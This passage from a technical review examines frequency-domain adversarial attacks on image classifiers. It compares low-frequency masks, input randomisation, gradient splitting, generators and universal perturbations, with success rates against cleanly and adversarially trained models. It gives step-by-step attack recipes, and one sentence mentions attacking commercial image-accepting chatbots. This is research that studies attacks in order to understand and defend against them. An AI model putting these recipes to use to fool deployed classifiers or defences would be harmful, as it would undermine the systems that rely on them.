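| Random | About 29 random rows and the matching columns | Any |

The mask names are a little misleading. The low mask keeps 43% of the frequency range along each axis, far more than the one eighth that suited random noise in Guo and colleagues' tests. The middle mask lies entirely in the upper part of the range, and neither mask covers indices 128 to 190. The comparison is therefore between fairly coarse and very fine patterns, and it cannot show exactly where the benefit ends. Sharma and colleagues also tried $n$ = 256, 64 and 32. At $n = 32$, the finest wave in the low mask repeats about every 19 pixels.

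### Results on ImageNet

The test used 1,000 images from the development kit of the NeurIPS 2017 competition. Untargeted attacks ran for one or ten steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and targeted attacks ran for ten steps with a budget of 32/255.

The cleanly trained target was NasNet, a network whose architecture came from an automated search. The adversarially trained target was an Inception-ResNet v2, which all of the competition's top four defences had used as one of their classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also placed the preprocessor from each of those defences in front of this model, which gave four more targets:

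- The winning defence used a denoiser, trained so that the classifier's output for a denoised image would match its output for the clean one.
- The runner-up resized and padded each image at random.
- The third-placed defence sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated it.
- The fourth applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

The low-frequency mask beat the mid-frequency, high-frequency and random masks in every setting. All four masks shrink the search space equally, so a smaller search space alone does not explain the benefit. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave results similar to the low-frequency mask's.

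The low mask also beats the unrestricted attack on some models but not others. The table gives untargeted success rates after ten steps, with the unrestricted attack before each arrow and the low mask at $n = 128$ after it. The last column averages the four preprocessors.

| Surrogate | NasNet (cleanly trained) | Adversarially trained model | Same model with preprocessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 30% → 27% | 9% → 18% | 10% → 18% |
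| Three cleanly trained models | 70% → 65% | 18% → 46% | 21% → 45% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 8% → 39% | 8% → 37% | 7% → 36% |
| Three adversarially trained models | 19% → 62% | 13% → 60% | 13% → 57% |

Over all 20 combinations of a surrogate set and a defended target, the average success rate rose from 13% to 39%. With a single step it rose from 8% to 22%.

The mask reduced transfer between cleanly trained models by three to five percentage points after ten steps and by four to five after one. This finding comes from a single cleanly trained target.

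The bottom-left cells of the table are the most surprising. The mask more than tripled the success rate against NasNet when the surrogates were adversarially trained, even though NasNet had no defence. The mask therefore helped whenever the target, the surrogates, or both had been adversarially trained.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that defended models are roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. This holds when the surrogates are adversarially trained (60% against 62%), but with three cleanly trained surrogates the defended model was less vulnerable (46% against 65%). The two target models also have different architectures, which may partly explain a difference between them or hide one.

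Targeted transfer to the defended models failed with or without the mask, even at twice the budget. Low-frequency perturbations made it easier to cause an error on an unseen model, but they did not let the attacker choose the class the model predicted.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had access to the adversarially trained model but not to the preprocessor in front of it. In this setting, low-frequency perturbations did far better than unrestricted ones, including in targeted attacks. The success rate was the same with and without the winning denoiser, so the denoiser gave no protection.

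For an attacker with full access to the target, the mask was useful mainly when time was short. On the adversarially trained model, it raised the success rate of one-step untargeted attacks and ten-step targeted attacks. Ten-step untargeted attacks already succeeded so often without the mask that it could not improve on them. On NasNet, the mask only weakened the attack.

### CIFAR-10

The benefit disappeared on CIFAR-10's 32×32-pixel images, as it did for SimBA-DCT. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model on 1,000 test images, using ten steps and a budget of 8/255. A mask with $n = 32$ keeps every frequency, so the first row shows the unrestricted attack.

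| n | Share of coefficients kept | White-box | Transfer, adversarially trained surrogate | Transfer, cleanly trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 6% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The model misclassified 12.9% of clean test images, so perturbations from a cleanly trained surrogate had almost no effect at any $n$. In the other two columns, every tighter mask weakened the attack.

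Sharma and colleagues attribute this to image size, because such small images don't contain a wide range of frequencies to choose from. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) provides some support. It found that CIFAR-10 models were sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while models for Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images, were much more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. But the CIFAR-10 model that Sharma and colleagues tested also differed from the ImageNet defences in how it was trained. Mądry and colleagues had computed strong iterative attacks against it throughout training, which may have protected it better at low frequencies. Because both the images and the training differed, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

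### Did adversarial training leave low frequencies exposed?

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet defences reduced vulnerability mostly outside the low band. RBC Borealis, the institute where they worked, explains in its summary of the paper that a defence designed to counter the high-frequency noise of unrestricted attacks may remain vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. The white-box results fit this account. The low mask worked about equally well against NasNet and the adversarially trained model, while the unrestricted attack worked much better against NasNet.

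The gain on NasNet from adversarially trained surrogates needs another explanation, since NasNet had no adversarial training that could have left it vulnerable in a particular frequency band. Sharma and colleagues also propose that cleanly trained models share weaknesses at many frequencies, while defended models share them mainly at low frequencies. If so, an unrestricted attack on an adversarially trained surrogate could use its perturbation budget on fine patterns that fool only that surrogate, and the low-frequency mask would prevent this.

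One result counts somewhat against the idea that low-frequency weaknesses are the ones models share. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) measured how well perturbations transferred between an ordinary model and models trained on images with their high frequencies filtered out. Transfer got worse in both directions as the filter removed more of the frequency range. However, training on blurred images may itself create weaknesses.

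Sharma and colleagues did not settle why models would remain vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. These perturbations might be intrinsically hard to defend against, or adversarial training might rarely produce low-frequency examples to learn from. Later experiments provide evidence against both explanations, at least in their simple form.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divided the frequency range into four bands and trained models on adversarial perturbations from one band at a time. Each model did well against attacks in its own band, including the lowest, so training can defend against low-frequency attacks. However, models trained on low frequencies withstood attacks from a narrower range of frequencies than models trained on middle or high ones.

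Modas measured the perturbations that arise during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found their energy always concentrated at low frequencies, with hardly any at high ones. Yet the training changed the margin most in high-frequency directions. The margin is the distance an image can move in a given set of directions before the label changes. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) found the same pattern for several networks and standard datasets. Adversarial training greatly increased the margins at high frequencies, but the smallest margins were still at low ones.

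Adversarially trained networks therefore still seem most vulnerable at low frequencies, but on CIFAR-10 the reason cannot be a shortage of low-frequency training examples. Such a shortage could still explain the vulnerability of the 2017 ImageNet defences, which were trained on different attacks.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates

Finished models show an effect similar to the one Modas measured. Attacks on adversarially trained models tend to produce smoother perturbations, even without a mask. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that projected gradient descent (PGD) perturbations from a cleanly trained model had more high-frequency content than natural images, which are mostly smooth, while those from an adversarially trained model had a frequency distribution similar to that of natural images. In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation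 against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) also found more low-frequency energy in perturbations from an adversarially trained model on ImageNet.

This fits how adversarially trained models use images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) restored the frequencies of filtered images from low to high and found that these models' accuracy rose faster at the low end and then flattened. They rely more on coarse content, so an attacker has more to gain by disturbing it.

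The contrast can also lie in the middle frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) analysed PGD perturbations on ImageNet from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The cleanly trained version relied less on high frequencies than a comparable CIFAR-10 model did, and stood out most in the middle of the range. The analysis rescaled each model's frequency profile to between 0 and 1, so it compares the profiles' shapes, not their amounts of energy.

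An attacker who wants smooth perturbations can therefore change the surrogate instead of adding a mask. Zhang and colleagues did this to stop unauthorised face recognition systems from matching photographs. They adversarially trained one surrogate with a budget of 4 brightness steps. They then combined it with a second, trained for fewer rounds with a budget of 1, to bring in somewhat higher frequencies. Averaged over nine target models on one set of face photographs, their strongest basic attack had these success rates:

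| Surrogate | Budget 16/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanly trained | 39% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained | 59% | 14% |
| Two adversarially trained models | 88% | 43% |

The single adversarially trained surrogate beat the cleanly trained one on all nine targets at the larger budget but lost on eight at the smaller one. Smooth perturbations may therefore have an advantage only at a budget large enough that, as Sharma and colleagues found, people can see them. The pair of surrogates did best in every case, but an attack on two models usually transfers better than an attack on one, so not all of that gain comes from frequency. The "mid" frequencies that Zhang and colleagues wanted to add, at indices of about 20 to 40 out of 112, would have passed through Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency mask.

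A much larger comparison comes from Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, including vision transformers, and tested transfer from four smaller architectures to eight larger ones, each in a cleanly and an adversarially trained version. The attack combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph. With a budget of 16/255, the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images was:

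| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Cleanly trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Cleanly trained | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy more, and so transferred better, against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues explain this by the image regions that influence each model. For an ostrich, the head, body and legs influenced an adversarially trained network, while feather texture and background influenced a cleanly trained one. Smooth perturbations are plausibly part of the explanation, but the experiment does not test this because it did not measure frequency.

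The unrestricted attacks of 2019 gave the opposite result. Attacks built on three adversarially trained surrogates fooled NasNet only 19% of the time, compared with 70% for attacks built on three cleanly trained ones. The adversarially trained surrogates cannot have been producing the smooth perturbations that later work found, because the mask would then have had little effect. A likely cause of the discrepancy is the kind of adversarial training. Some of the 2017 models learned partly from examples computed on other networks, while Awad and colleagues kept updating each perturbation against the model they were training. The attacks and architectures also differed, so this remains a guess.

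### Later tests between cleanly trained models

Later papers sometimes repeat Sharma and colleagues' 2019 finding without its conditions. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a paper on attacking commercial chatbots that accept images, says that early studies obtained stronger transfer simply by restricting perturbations to low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues had found that this restriction weakened transfer for cleanly trained models.

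Nobody appears to have repeated the four-mask comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is a smaller one by Zhang and colleagues, who computed single-step perturbations on a ResNet-18, removed the top fifth of the frequency range along each axis, and applied the result to a ResNet-50. Both networks were cleanly trained on ImageNet. The filtered perturbations succeeded less often than the originals, in agreement with the 2019 result. After JPEG compression at quality 50, which removes much of an image's fine detail, the filtered perturbations succeeded more often than the originals. Removing high frequencies can therefore help a perturbation transfer between undefended models if the image is compressed before it is classified. Zhang and colleagues restricted frequencies less than Sharma and colleagues did, and apparently filtered the perturbation only after computing it.

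Transfer between different kinds of architecture may be another exception. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) adjusts the compressed code that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to represent a picture. The generator's decoder turns small changes in this code into mostly smooth changes in the image. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled four cleanly trained transformer-type models 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best rival attack. On four other convolutional networks, which are closer to the surrogate in architecture, it averaged 91%, compared with 94% for the best rival. The pattern was the same with a ResNet-152 surrogate, but with a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the new attack did best on every target.

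The ResNet results suggest that smooth perturbations are most useful when surrogate and target have little else in common, but frequency was not the only difference between the attacks. Shaar and colleagues also randomly resized and cropped the image during the attack, which improves transfer by itself. They enforced their 16/255 budget with a penalty rather than a hard limit, so some pixels could change by more.

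## Other frequency-domain attacks designed for transfer

A low-frequency mask fixes the band before the attack begins. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, it helped only when the target or the surrogates had been adversarially trained. Most later attacks that use a frequency transform keep the whole frequency range but differ in how they use it. Some randomise the surrogate's input image, and some split its gradient. Others train a network to produce the perturbation, or search in the compressed code of an image generator. Several of them change more than frequency, so a high success rate alone does not show that the frequency treatment caused it.

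### Randomising the image

Perturbations computed on several surrogates at once usually transfer better, but varied models are expensive to collect or train. Model augmentation imitates a set of models by showing one surrogate many altered copies of the image. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, make these copies with the DCT. They had computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each DCT coefficient and found that its pattern differed greatly between models. Randomly reweighting the coefficients should therefore make one model behave more like several. An altered copy is

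$$T(x) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x+\xi)\odot M\big),$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, $M$ is a grid of random numbers and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each iteration of the attack has five steps:

1. Add noise with a standard deviation of 16 brightness steps to the current image.
2. Take the DCT of each whole colour channel and multiply every coefficient by its own random number between 0.5 and 1.5.
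3. Transform back, give the result to the surrogate, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
4. Do this 20 times and average the gradients.
5. Change every pixel value by 1.6 brightness steps in the direction of the average gradient's sign, keeping the total change within 16.

The random numbers act twice. They alter the image in step 2, and by the chain rule they also reweight the gradient in step 3. If $g$ is the gradient at the altered copy, the gradient at the current image is

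$$\nabla_x J(T(x),y) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(g)\big).$$

The attack makes it harder for the perturbation to depend on one exact balance of frequencies. It favours no band, because the entries of $M$ average 1.

Long and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on five other networks trained on clean images. With momentum added, their attack succeeded 84% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the momentum iterative method (MIM) alone. (The averages in the paper are higher because they include Inception v3 itself.) Part of the gain over MIM comes from extra computation, since ten iterations use 200 gradients per image instead of ten. Variance tuning is a fairer comparison because it also samples 20 points around the image at each iteration but uses no frequency transform, and it reached 68%.

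Two further tests support the use of the DCT. When Long and colleagues applied the same noise and random multiplication directly to the pixels, the average success rate of attacks generated on Inception v3 fell by 15 percentage points. Cutting the image into blocks before the transform also weakened the attack, possibly because changing small blocks independently breaks up any pattern wider than a block.

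The attack can also be combined with other methods. Nine defences were tested, including three adversarially trained models and several preprocessors from the NeurIPS 2017 competition. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, a combination of momentum, random resizing and gradient blurring succeeded 39.0% of the time. Adding the frequency randomisation raised this to 74.7%, and adding rescaled copies of the image raised it to 79.3%. The best competing method, which mixes in parts of other photographs, reached 66.1%. With four surrogates, the gap narrowed to 95.4% against 89.8%, as expected if the random copies partly substitute for additional models. These networks and defences all date from 2022 or earlier.

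*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* (2026) applies a similar idea to low frequencies. At every iteration, the attacker makes several views of the image, each preserving low frequencies over a randomly chosen range, and optimises the perturbation across all of them so that it doesn't become too dependent on a particular frequency pattern. Adding this method to existing iterative attacks improved their transfer to standard models, and often improved transfer to adversarially trained models by more.

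If each view is a low-pass filter, the chain-rule formula above still holds, with ones and zeros in $M$ instead of random weights. The lowest frequencies contribute to the gradient in every view, while a higher frequency contributes only in views whose cutoff is above it. Averaging therefore turns a sharp frequency mask into a gradual one. This would explain why the gains are often larger on adversarially trained targets, and why attacks on ordinary targets do not weaken as they did under Sharma and colleagues' mask.

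### Splitting the gradient

*Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) modifies the gradient rather than the image. The paper reports the ratio of gradient energy above a frequency boundary to energy below it for two ImageNet models: 1.75 for a ResNet-50 and 0.88 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. An attacker who follows the ResNet's gradient may therefore use too much of the perturbation budget on fine texture that has little effect on a transformer. Season keeps both the high- and low-frequency parts of the gradient but prevents either from dominating.

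The method wraps around an existing attack, which supplies a gradient $g$ at each iteration. A Gaussian blur $K_\sigma$ with a standard deviation of one pixel separates it into two parts:

$$g^L = K_\sigma * g, \qquad g^H = g - g^L .$$

This is a mild blur, which passes waves longer than about five pixels at more than half strength. The attacker rescales both parts to a similar size, accumulates momentum for each one separately, and takes a signed step with each. This builds up two perturbations, $\delta^L$ and $\delta^H$. Before adding them, the attacker removes from the fine one whatever it shares with the smooth one:

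$$\hat\delta^H = \delta^H - \frac{\langle \delta^H, \delta^L\rangle}{\|\delta^L\|_2^2}\,\delta^L .$$

The two are then perpendicular. A strict division of DCT coefficients would make the two gradient parts perpendicular from the start, but a Gaussian blur and the sign function both let them overlap. Finally, the attacker clips the sum to the budget.

Season also includes a step meant to move fine detail into the background. The attacker finds the 15% of pixels where the clean image's gradient is smallest and multiplies $g^H$ by 0.7 everywhere else. As published, this step should have almost no effect, because the attack uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, and weights that are positive and constant throughout the attack cannot change that sign. Yet in a test on three target models, applying the weights to the split gradient gave a gain of about 1.5 percentage points. Either the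 code applies the weights differently from the equations, or the gain is noise.

With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, Wang, Gao and Xu added Season to eight attacks and measured transfer to eight unseen networks, using 5,000 photographs. The average gain was 6.6 points, but it varied widely:

| Base attack | Without Season | With Season |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled copies of the image | 58.6% | 74.6% |
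| Blurred gradient (TIM) | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| Variance tuning | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| Momentum (MIM) | 63.7% | 67.8% |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 82.9% | 83.8% |

The strongest base attack, DIM, gained only one point. In a further test, Wang, Gao and Xu used five different surrogates and two budgets, with MIM and DIM as the base attacks. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.6, with an average gain of 1.1. Season therefore helps some attacks considerably but adds little to those that already use random resizing, such as DIM.

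In the test on three targets, splitting the gradient without the weights or the projection raised MIM's success on ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 33.9% and left its success on ResNet-101 almost unchanged. This is consistent with the idea that an ordinary ResNet gradient underrepresents the smooth patterns that transformers respond to. The effect is modest, since about two thirds of the attacks on the transformer still failed.

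### Generators

An attacker can also train a neural network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. Training is slow, but the trained generator can perturb each image in a single pass. Because it learns from many images, it is less likely to overfit any one of them.

Wang, Shi and Wang (2023), in *LFAA*, use a generator for targeted transfer, which failed in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. LFAA stands for Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack, but the name is misleading. The attacker first blurs the photograph with a Gaussian filter $W$ of standard deviation 4 pixels, then adds the output of the generator $G$ for the chosen class $c$, and clips the result to within $\varepsilon$ of the original photograph:

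$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(G(x,c) + W*x\big).$$

Before clipping, the perturbation is therefore $G(x,c) - (x - W*x)$, which replaces the photograph's fine detail with the generator's pattern. The low frequencies in the attack's name are the ones it keeps from the photograph, though the generator may alter them too.

Wang, Shi and Wang got the idea for this design from a simple experiment, in which they gave 1,000 photographs the fine detail of a picture of a bull mastiff. Five networks then misclassified between 21% and 42% of the photographs, but labelled at most 6% as bull mastiffs. Making the networks predict a chosen class required a trained pattern.

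LFAA's generator was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its targeted success rate averaged 47% on five other networks, compared with 31% for C-GSP, an earlier generator with the same architecture but no blur. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the averages were only 16% for LFAA and 13% for C-GSP. MIM, which uses no generator, stayed below 1% on every unseen network. Most of the progress in targeted transfer therefore came from using a generator, and the blur added between 3 and 16 points. LFAA did better than C-GSP against five of seven defences, but worse against one adversarially trained model (18.2% against 23.5%) and a trained purifier.

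FACL-Attack also trains a generator, but for untargeted attacks on models that may recognise quite different classes. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *FACL-Attack*, assume that the lowest frequencies carry colour and the highest carry texture, both of which vary from one collection of images to another. Shape and structure, in their view, lie in the middle and vary less. Their training objective pushes the generator to disturb the middle:

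$$L = \mathrm{sim}(z_m, z'_m) - \mathrm{sim}(z_{lh}, z'_{lh}).$$

Here $z_m$ holds the features that a middle layer of the surrogate computes from the clean image's middle frequencies, and $z_{lh}$ holds those from its low and high frequencies together. Primes mark the same features for the attacked image, and sim is cosine similarity. Minimising $L$ drives the middle-band features of the clean and attacked images apart and keeps their other features close. A second term does the same for the features of the whole image.

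The training images also pass through a version of Long and colleagues' transform that rescales only the low- and high-frequency coefficients. The random scaling factors lie between 0.99 and 1.01, so they have almost no effect. The added noise, with a standard deviation of 8, is much larger and affects every frequency, including the middle ones that the method is meant to preserve.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255, FACL-Attack reduced the average accuracy of six other ImageNet networks from 74.8% on clean images to 22.7%. The generator it builds on reduced it to 28.7%. On models that identify birds, cars and aircraft, which the generator had never seen in training, accuracy fell to 44.1%, against 51.1% for the earlier generator. Randomising the whole frequency range gave 47.2%, and randomising only the outer bands, without the new objective, gave 46.2%, so confining the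 randomisation to certain bands contributed about one point. FACL-Attack at a budget of 9/255 also slightly outperformed the earlier generator at 10/255.

### Searching in a compressed code

The Latent Transfer Attack of Shaar and colleagues needs no training of its own. It adjusts a photograph's Stable Diffusion code for 150 steps under a soft limit of 16/255. At each step, it averages the surrogate's loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the decoded image. Every ten steps, it blurs the accumulated change in the code.

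The resulting perturbations are much smoother than those of the rival attacks. Shaar and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the perturbations for 100 images and found that their energy was concentrated near zero frequency and fell off more steeply than that of any rival attack. The smoothness comes from the decoder, which was trained on natural images, and not from a frequency mask.

It is hard to tell how much smoothness helps, because the perturbations are also larger than those of rival attacks. Shaar and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness steps. An attack with a hard limit of 16/255 cannot exceed 16 on this measure. Encoding and decoding the photograph alone changes it by about 13. The advantage over rivals on transformer models was therefore not measured at equal perturbation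 budgets.

The same problem affects a test of the blurring step. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, adjusting the code alone succeeded 96.8% of the time on average, counting attacks on the surrogate itself. Adding the blur reduced the success rate to 82.0%, but it also reduced the typical perturbation from about 26 brightness steps to 18. The lower success rate might come from the smoother code, the smaller perturbation or both.

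The full attack, generated on a ResNet-50, had an average success rate of 70.8% against five defences, compared with 47.9% for the best competing attack. Eight people judged 19% of the attacked images to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of clean photographs. The changes were about as noticeable as those made by the strongest pixel-based attacks in the study.

### One perturbation for every image

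A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Deng and Karam (2020) divide the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and limit the change to each DCT coefficient separately. Each limit is twice the smallest visible change at that frequency, as estimated by a model of human vision. The limit is about 6 at the most visible frequencies and 69 at the finest, where people notice changes least. The attacker updates the pattern image by image, as in an existing pixel-based method, and reduces any coefficient that exceeds its limit.

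They sorted the 64 coefficients of each block by the sum of their two indices into low (up to 3), middle (4 to 10) and high (11 to 14) bands. Patterns in the middle band changed far more predictions than those in either other band, and slightly more than the pixel-based method with a budget of 10/255. Patterns that combined middle and high frequencies changed the predicted label for 91.7% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

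The middle band, however, has 44 coefficients, while the low and high bands have ten each. If every coefficient reaches its limit, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 7 brightness steps in the low band, 14 in the middle and 18 in the high. The larger allowed change may be enough to explain the middle band's advantage over the low band, but it can't explain the advantage over the high band, which was allowed more change.

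Deng and Karam asked which frequencies do the most damage at a given level of visibility. Sharma and colleagues allowed the same pixel change in every band and ignored visibility. People see smooth patterns easily, so these patterns rank lower under Deng and Karam's criterion, even if classifiers respond to them strongly.

### Preserving or weakening low frequencies

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Samples through Frequency-Domain Attenuation*, report that weakening low frequencies improves transfer, whereas frequency-consistent regularisation improves it by preserving them. They argue that iterative attacks rely too much on low frequencies and compare this to a model overfitting its training data. Their remedy resembles weight decay, a training technique that keeps a model's parameters small. The attacker uses a Fourier analysis of sensitivity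 to separate low from high frequencies, weakens the low ones, and reconstructs the image. Adding this method to existing attacks raised success rates by about 1.53% to 8.68%.

The two results would contradict each other only if they held for the same surrogates, targets and budgets. They cannot be compared directly, because the range of 1.53% to 8.68% is reported without any of these conditions, and the result for frequency-consistent regularisation does not include how large the improvement is. Other experiments in this section, whose conditions are reported, suggest that both results could be right.

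Whether the target has defences matters a great deal. Long and colleagues tested their attack with and without gradient blurring, which favours low frequencies, and kept random resizing, rescaled copies and momentum in both versions. With a budget of 16/255, blurring raised average success against the nine defences by about 4 to 5 percentage points for each of four cleanly trained surrogates. The benefit was largest on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, where the success rate with Inception v3 as the surrogate rose from 64.8% to 77.9%. Blurring slightly reduced success against a defence based on JPEG compression.

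Season gives the opposite result for cleanly trained targets. With a cleanly trained ResNet-50 and eight such targets, it added 15.5 points to the attack that blurs its gradient, at the same budget. Wang, Gao and Xu attribute this gain to restoring the high frequencies that the blur had suppressed, but Season also makes other changes that may account for some of it. Both findings agree with Sharma and colleagues' results for defended and cleanly trained targets. Peng and colleagues' result fits the same pattern if they mostly attacked cleanly trained models. The results would clearly conflict only if weakening low frequencies also improved transfer to adversarially trained targets.

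"Low frequency" also covers different ranges. The table gives each boundary as a wavelength along one image axis. The two Gaussian blurs have no sharp boundary, so the table gives the wavelength above which a wave keeps more than half its strength.

| Work | Name of the band | Wave length |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, widest low mask | Low | 4.7 pixels or longer |
| Wang, Gao and Xu (Season) | Low | About 5 pixels or longer |
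| Deng and Karam | Low | About 5 pixels or longer |
| Guo and colleagues, r = 1/8 | Low | 17 pixels or longer |
| Wang, Shi and Wang (LFAA) | Low | About 21 pixels or longer |
| Yang and colleagues (FACL-Attack) | Middle | 4 to 64 pixels |

Nearly all of FACL-Attack's middle band would pass through Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency mask. An attack that weakened waves longer than 64 pixels but kept those between 5 and 64 could therefore count as suppressing low frequencies by FACL-Attack's definition and preserving them by Sharma and colleagues'. Weakening low frequencies is also a milder change than removing them. An attack that already puts most of its energy into low frequencies may benefit from distributing it more evenly, even if removing those frequencies entirely would not help.

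### Choosing a band in advance

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, object to choosing the frequency band in advance. They point out that most frequency-based attacks insert a transform and a frequency mask into projected gradient descent (PGD) but still limit the perturbation with a pixel norm. The mask is not derived from the attacker's optimization problem, and the pixel norm does not account for the transform. They propose building the preference for certain patterns into the perturbation limit.

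Their transform uses Gabor waves, which are short wave patterns confined to one part of the image. A DCT wave extends across the whole image, while a Gabor wave has a position as well as a frequency. The set contains more waves than the image has pixels, so the waves overlap, and mathematicians call such a set a frame. If $\Psi$ measures how strongly each wave is present in a perturbation, the attacker solves

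$$\max_\delta J(x+\delta,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^\top M \delta \le \varepsilon^2, \qquad M = \mathrm{Re}(\Psi^* D\,\Psi).$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ gives less weight to waves that overlap heavily with others, so that redundant waves do not dominate the limit. The permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. At each step the attacker moves along $M^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient, so patterns that $M$ penalises lightly receive larger changes, but no frequency is set to zero. If the perturbation leaves the ellipsoid, the attacker multiplies it by $(I + 2\lambda M)^{-1}$ to bring it back to the nearest permitted point, choosing $\lambda$ so that the result lies exactly on the boundary.

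Kouni and colleagues tested transfer between cleanly trained models and between defended ones. The comparison included AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel-norm attacks for measuring robustness, and a version of PGD that uses a Fourier transform. The nominal budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes. Average success rates on unseen models were:

| Attack | ImageNet, cleanly trained | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-100, cleanly trained | CIFAR-100, defended |
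|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor waves | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| Fourier PGD | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |

These differences are large, but the budgets were matched by volume, which is unusual. The other two attacks had an ℓ∞ limit, and Kouni and colleagues sized their ellipsoid to have the same volume as the ℓ∞ region. An ellipsoid's volume depends on the product of its axis lengths, so doubling half of the axes and halving the rest leaves the volume unchanged but allows perturbations twice as long in half of the directions. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 such directions, and the attacker needs only those that fool the model. The method does not require each pixel to stay within 4/255 of its original value. The comparison also leaves out attacks built for transfer, such as that of Long and colleagues.

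The Gabor method also requires the attacker to favor some patterns before seeing the target. The attacker must select the spacing of the waves and the rule for their weights, which determine which patterns fit more easily within the limit. This preference is gradual, whereas a frequency mask either allows or excludes each frequency.

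## Why classifiers respond to low-frequency perturbations

Restricting a perturbation to low frequencies helps an attacker who has to guess the perturbation but hinders one who knows the gradient. A linear model reproduces both effects if its gradient has a disproportionately large share of its energy at low frequencies. It is harder to explain why a trained network's gradient would have this property. Researchers have looked for the reason in natural images generally, the particular dataset, the architecture and the training method.

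### A linear model

Suppose an image keeps its correct label as long as the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ is positive. The gradient of this score is $w$ everywhere. The shortest perturbation that lowers the score by $m$ has an ℓ2 length of $m/\|w\|$ and points along $-w$.

Now restrict the perturbation to a band of $k$ DCT coefficients out of $D$. Let $w_B$ be the part of $w$ inside the band, and let $s = \|w_B\|^2/\|w\|^2$ be the band's share of the gradient's energy, or squared length. The best direction is now $-w_B$, and each unit of length lowers the score by $\|w_B\| = \sqrt{s}\,\|w\|$. The attacker needs a length of

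$$\frac{m}{\|w_B\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\cdot\frac{m}{\|w\|} .$$

Since $s$ cannot exceed 1, the restriction never makes this attack cheaper.

With random noise, the number of dimensions matters too. A random perturbation of length 1 spreads its energy over every dimension it can use. It typically moves the score by $\|w\|/\sqrt{D}$ without the restriction and by $\|w_B\|/\sqrt{k}$ with it. The ratio of the two is

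$$\frac{\sqrt{s}\,\|w\|/\sqrt{k}}{\|w\|/\sqrt{D}} = \sqrt{\frac{sD}{k}} .$$

At a frequency ratio of $r = 1/8$, the low-frequency band has 1/64 of the dimensions, so noise confined to it moves the score $\sqrt{64s}$ times as far as noise spread across all frequencies. The low-frequency noise has the larger effect whenever $s$ is above 1/64.

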